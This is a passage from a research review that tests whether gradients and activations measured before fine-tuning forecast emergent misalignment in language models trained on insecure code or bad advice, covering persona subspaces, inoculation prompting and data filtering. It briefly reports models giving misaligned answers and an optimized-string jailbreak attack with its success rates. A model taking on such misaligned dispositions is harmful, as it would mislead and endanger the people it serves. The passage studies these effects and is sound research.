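Going by overlap alone, we would expect ordinary chat to cause more misalignment than insecure code, and scrambled data to cause the most. In a later experiment, Nadaf trained the model separately on equal amounts of harmful and harmless data from four fields. The model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time after the harmful training and 1.0% after the harmless training, yet the harmless training raised the likelihood of the stored misaligned answers almost as much as the harmful training did. Most of the overlap therefore reflects some general effect of fine-tuning, which Nadaf measured but could not explain.

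### How well the first step forecasts later training

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on both versions of the code, with three random seeds each, and measured the margin at six points up to step 375. Across the question groups, the first-step readings correlated with the later movement at 0.77 to 0.80. The relationship was already present at step 20 and hardly changed afterward, as we would expect if the starting gradients determined which answers were easiest to move.

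But the readings for one dataset predicted the movement under the other nearly as well. They mainly identify questions where any fine-tuning moves the margin a lot, not what the training data teaches. To predict the effect of the insecure framing, we need the small difference between the two readings.

That difference correctly predicts a larger rise for insecure code. Multiplying it by the slope that relates first-step readings to later movement gives a predicted extra rise of about 2 nats (natural-log units). The actual extra rise was 2.9 nats at step 20 and 4.5 at step 375. The judged answers did not show the same pattern.

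The initial margin helps explain why a large movement can have little visible effect. Before training, the aligned answer was ahead by 79 nats on average. Training on insecure code narrowed the margin by about 39 nats, which still left the misaligned answer far less likely. A model can also give many misaligned answers besides the stored one, so the margin is only loosely related to how often a judge rates answers as misaligned.

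The first step is also a poor guide to where long training ends. Nadaf compared the margin's gradient at the start of training with the complete weight changes of three published models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. These changes were even closer to perpendicular to the gradient than the first step on insecure code was, with cosines of 0.0028 to 0.0037, a seventh to a fifth of that step's value. The comparison is not exact because the training data differed.

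Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe how a model can lose its safety training even if there is no overlap at first. In their theory, a few directions in the weights matter for safety and the first fine-tuning steps avoid them, but curvature gradually bends the path toward them. The movement along these directions grows with the square of training time $t$, and the damage with the square of that movement, so

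$$\text{damage} \propto t^4$$

Doubling the training time then multiplies the damage by 16. The theory could explain why a first-order forecast misses later harm, but it assumes that the model starts at its best possible value for the behaviour, where the gradient is zero. Nadaf's margin has a nonzero gradient at the start. It also reached about 95% of its final average movement by step 20, which doesn't look like slow initial growth.

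Another of Nadaf's experiments suggests that the weight changes by the end of fine-tuning are too large for the linear account. Nadaf fine-tuned four copies of the model, each on bad data from a different field, then added the four weight changes together. In a linear model, their effects would add up too. But the log-probability of misaligned answers rose less in the combined model than in three of the four separate models.

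### Same code, different request

The framing of a request can seem to reverse the gradient, depending on how researchers measure it. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) computed gradients for the insecure and educational datasets in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Gradients from the same dataset tended to be similar, while gradients from different datasets were often orthogonal or pointed in opposite directions. Giordani concludes that the two framings could pull the model in opposing directions, even though the code in the answers is identical.

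Giordani's result can be consistent with Nadaf's near-identical readings because Giordani subtracted the mean gradient before comparing. For example, if the gradients for two framings are (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine is 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Both studies can therefore be right that the framing makes a difference, but training follows the gradients before this subtraction, which may be almost the same. Giordani also looked at only one weight matrix.

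Nadaf also found that inoculation prompting reduced how strongly the first training step pushed the model toward misalignment, by slightly more than the difference between the insecure and educational versions. A scrambled framing of the same length had about a tenth of the effect. This supports the persona account's explanation of inoculation prompting, but Nadaf did not train the models further to see whether their answers changed.

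### Finding the harmful examples

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether gradients can separate insecure code from secure code before a model trains on either. It compared gradients on 6,000 examples of each with gradients on misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The table shows how often a random insecure example's gradient overlapped more with those of the misaligned answers than a random secure example's did.

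| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.1% | 86.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the gradients before fine-tuning predicted poorly in Qwen and did worse than chance in Mistral. After fine-tuning, Mistral's gradients separated the datasets well. If its gradients had stayed fixed, as the linear account assumes, its two columns would match. To save computation, Reddy and colleagues used compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of layers, so the test could have missed an overlap in earlier layers.

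Gradient overlap can track the causes of misalignment when it is computed on an already misaligned model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) scored examples of bad career advice by how strongly they seemed to contribute to misalignment, then retrained the model without some of them. The model trained on the full dataset gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered this to 40%, removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth made little difference. Simple gradient similarity worked almost as well as a method that corrects for curvature but needs more computation. *Concept Influence* (2026) also checks such scores by retraining, on four other datasets. However, Paulo and colleagues could compute their scores only after a model had become misaligned.

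Forecasts work better when the training data and the harm are more closely related. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model, with no harmful fine-tuning, to measure the gradient overlap between 939,343 ordinary training examples and unsafe answers to harmful requests. They removed the fifth of the examples with the most overlap and trained three other models on the rest. On one of these models, an attack that adds a specially optimized string to harmful requests succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 47.7% after training on all the data. Filtering with a language model that read the examples had almost no effect, and the attack succeeded 47.3% of the time. The overlap was easier to detect here, perhaps because agreeing to a harmful request has more in common with ordinary helpfulness than praising a dictator has with insecure code.

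### Predicting answers from activations

Activations offer a cheaper forecast. For a single weight matrix and a single token, the gradient is $b\,a^\top$, where $a$ is the activation that enters the matrix and $b$ is the gradient with respect to its output. The inner product of the gradients on two inputs is then

$$(a^\top a')(b^\top b')$$

Similar activations make the first factor large, but the second can still be small or negative. Activations should therefore help predict how strongly a lesson carries over to a question, but not whether the model's answer will improve or get worse.

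Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning it on narrow bad data. They fitted a statistical predictor to estimate from these activations how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to each question would be. On questions left out of the fit, this predictor explained 22% to 52% of the variation in alignment. Its typical error was 3 to 7.5 points smaller than that of always predicting the average.

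The statistical model needs scores from the fine-tuned model on other questions, so this is not quite a forecast made before training. But it shows that a question's vulnerability depends partly on how the language model represents it before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also found that when a test question's activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts, fine-tuning shifted the two in more similar directions. We would expect this from the kernel, and it agrees with the finding of Li, Dai and colleagues that questions closer to the training data get more evil answers.

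### Removing a persona subspace

None of these forecasts shows which internal structure carries the change. Nadaf looked for this structure in the model before fine-tuning. The model read the same answers after each of two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the prompts' different descriptions of the speaker.

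Nadaf extracted four directions from these differences in each of four fields: medicine, finance, sports and code. The subspaces overlapped by 51%, compared with less than 0.1% for random ones. Only 18% of what they shared lay within a similar subspace for writing style. Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the model, or added its leading direction, and measured how often the answers were misaligned. A score of 1 for the narrow behaviour means that the model always gives bad advice in the training field.

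| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Narrow behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice, nothing removed | 27.7% | 0.90 |
| Random subspace removed from activations during fine-tuning | 27.5% | not given |
| Persona subspace removed from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Persona subspace removed from weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 0.82 |
| Persona direction added to the original model, no fine-tuning | up to 45.4% | not applicable |

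The last row shows that the direction is enough to cause misalignment, and a random vector of the same size had no such effect. The removal experiment is harder to interpret, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on. Nadaf may have removed a disposition toward misalignment or the model's ability to play any bad character. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model answered questions, cut misalignment by 36%, so a trained model's misalignment must also depend on something outside the subspace.

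It may seem odd that the same projection did nothing to the weight gradients. But a change in the weights can affect an activation without pointing in the same direction as that activation. To first order, a weight change $\delta$ moves the activations along a persona direction $v$ by

$$v^\top J_h(x)\,\delta$$

Blocking this movement would require removing the component of the gradient along $J_h(x)^\top v$. Nadaf instead stopped two kinds of weight matrix from writing directly along the persona directions. Other changes to those matrices could still affect the same activations through later layers, so the null result doesn't count against the linear account. A fairer test would repeat Kitkana and Arora's intervention and remove, at every step, the part of the fine-tuning gradient that raises the misalignment margin.

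Nadaf came closer to this by finding the weight directions shared by the three published misaligned models and preventing fine-tuning from using them. This reduced the margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 when random directions were blocked. But the model also lost much of its ability to write as a bad character on request, and judged misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The loss curved about seven times as sharply along the shared directions as along random ones, so a small movement along them has a large effect. That fits the explanation of why the general solution needs a smaller weight change than the narrow one.

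Nadaf tried three edits to the weights after fine-tuning, and none worked. In the most informative test, the same dose of the persona direction as before was still enough to bring the misalignment back.

### What the forecasts say about each account

These experiments partly support the linear account. Initial gradient overlap predicts which kind of noise teaches a student most about digits, and on which questions a language model's margin will move most. But it ranks ordinary chat above insecure code, and the gradients of at least one model changed substantially during fine-tuning. Overlap, as measured so far, does not predict which dataset will make a model misaligned.

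The persona account explains why the framing of the code affects the first step and why persona directions extracted in advance can produce misalignment, but not why most of the overlap is the same for harmful and harmless data. The injection experiment supports the single-direction account, but removing four directions from a trained model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

The data account has not had a comparable test. Following the log-linear theory, researchers could score each example by how much a prompt describing a malicious author raises the example's probability. They could then compare the scores for the insecure, educational and secure datasets before training on any of them.

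All of Nadaf's own measurements come from one model with 14 billion weights, trained with LoRA, and emergent misalignment varies too much between models to generalise from one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Nadaf also extracted the persona subspace from a finished chat model, so the subspace could have formed during pretraining or during later training as an assistant.

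A single misalignment score is also too coarse to test a theory about which traits will move, but the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Researchers could compute the gradient overlap between each of its datasets and each behaviour in the original models, then subtract the overlap for good answers to the same prompts to remove the general effect of fine-tuning. They could record these predictions before training, then check whether gradient overlap predicts the pattern of misbehaviour better than the average across the other datasets does.
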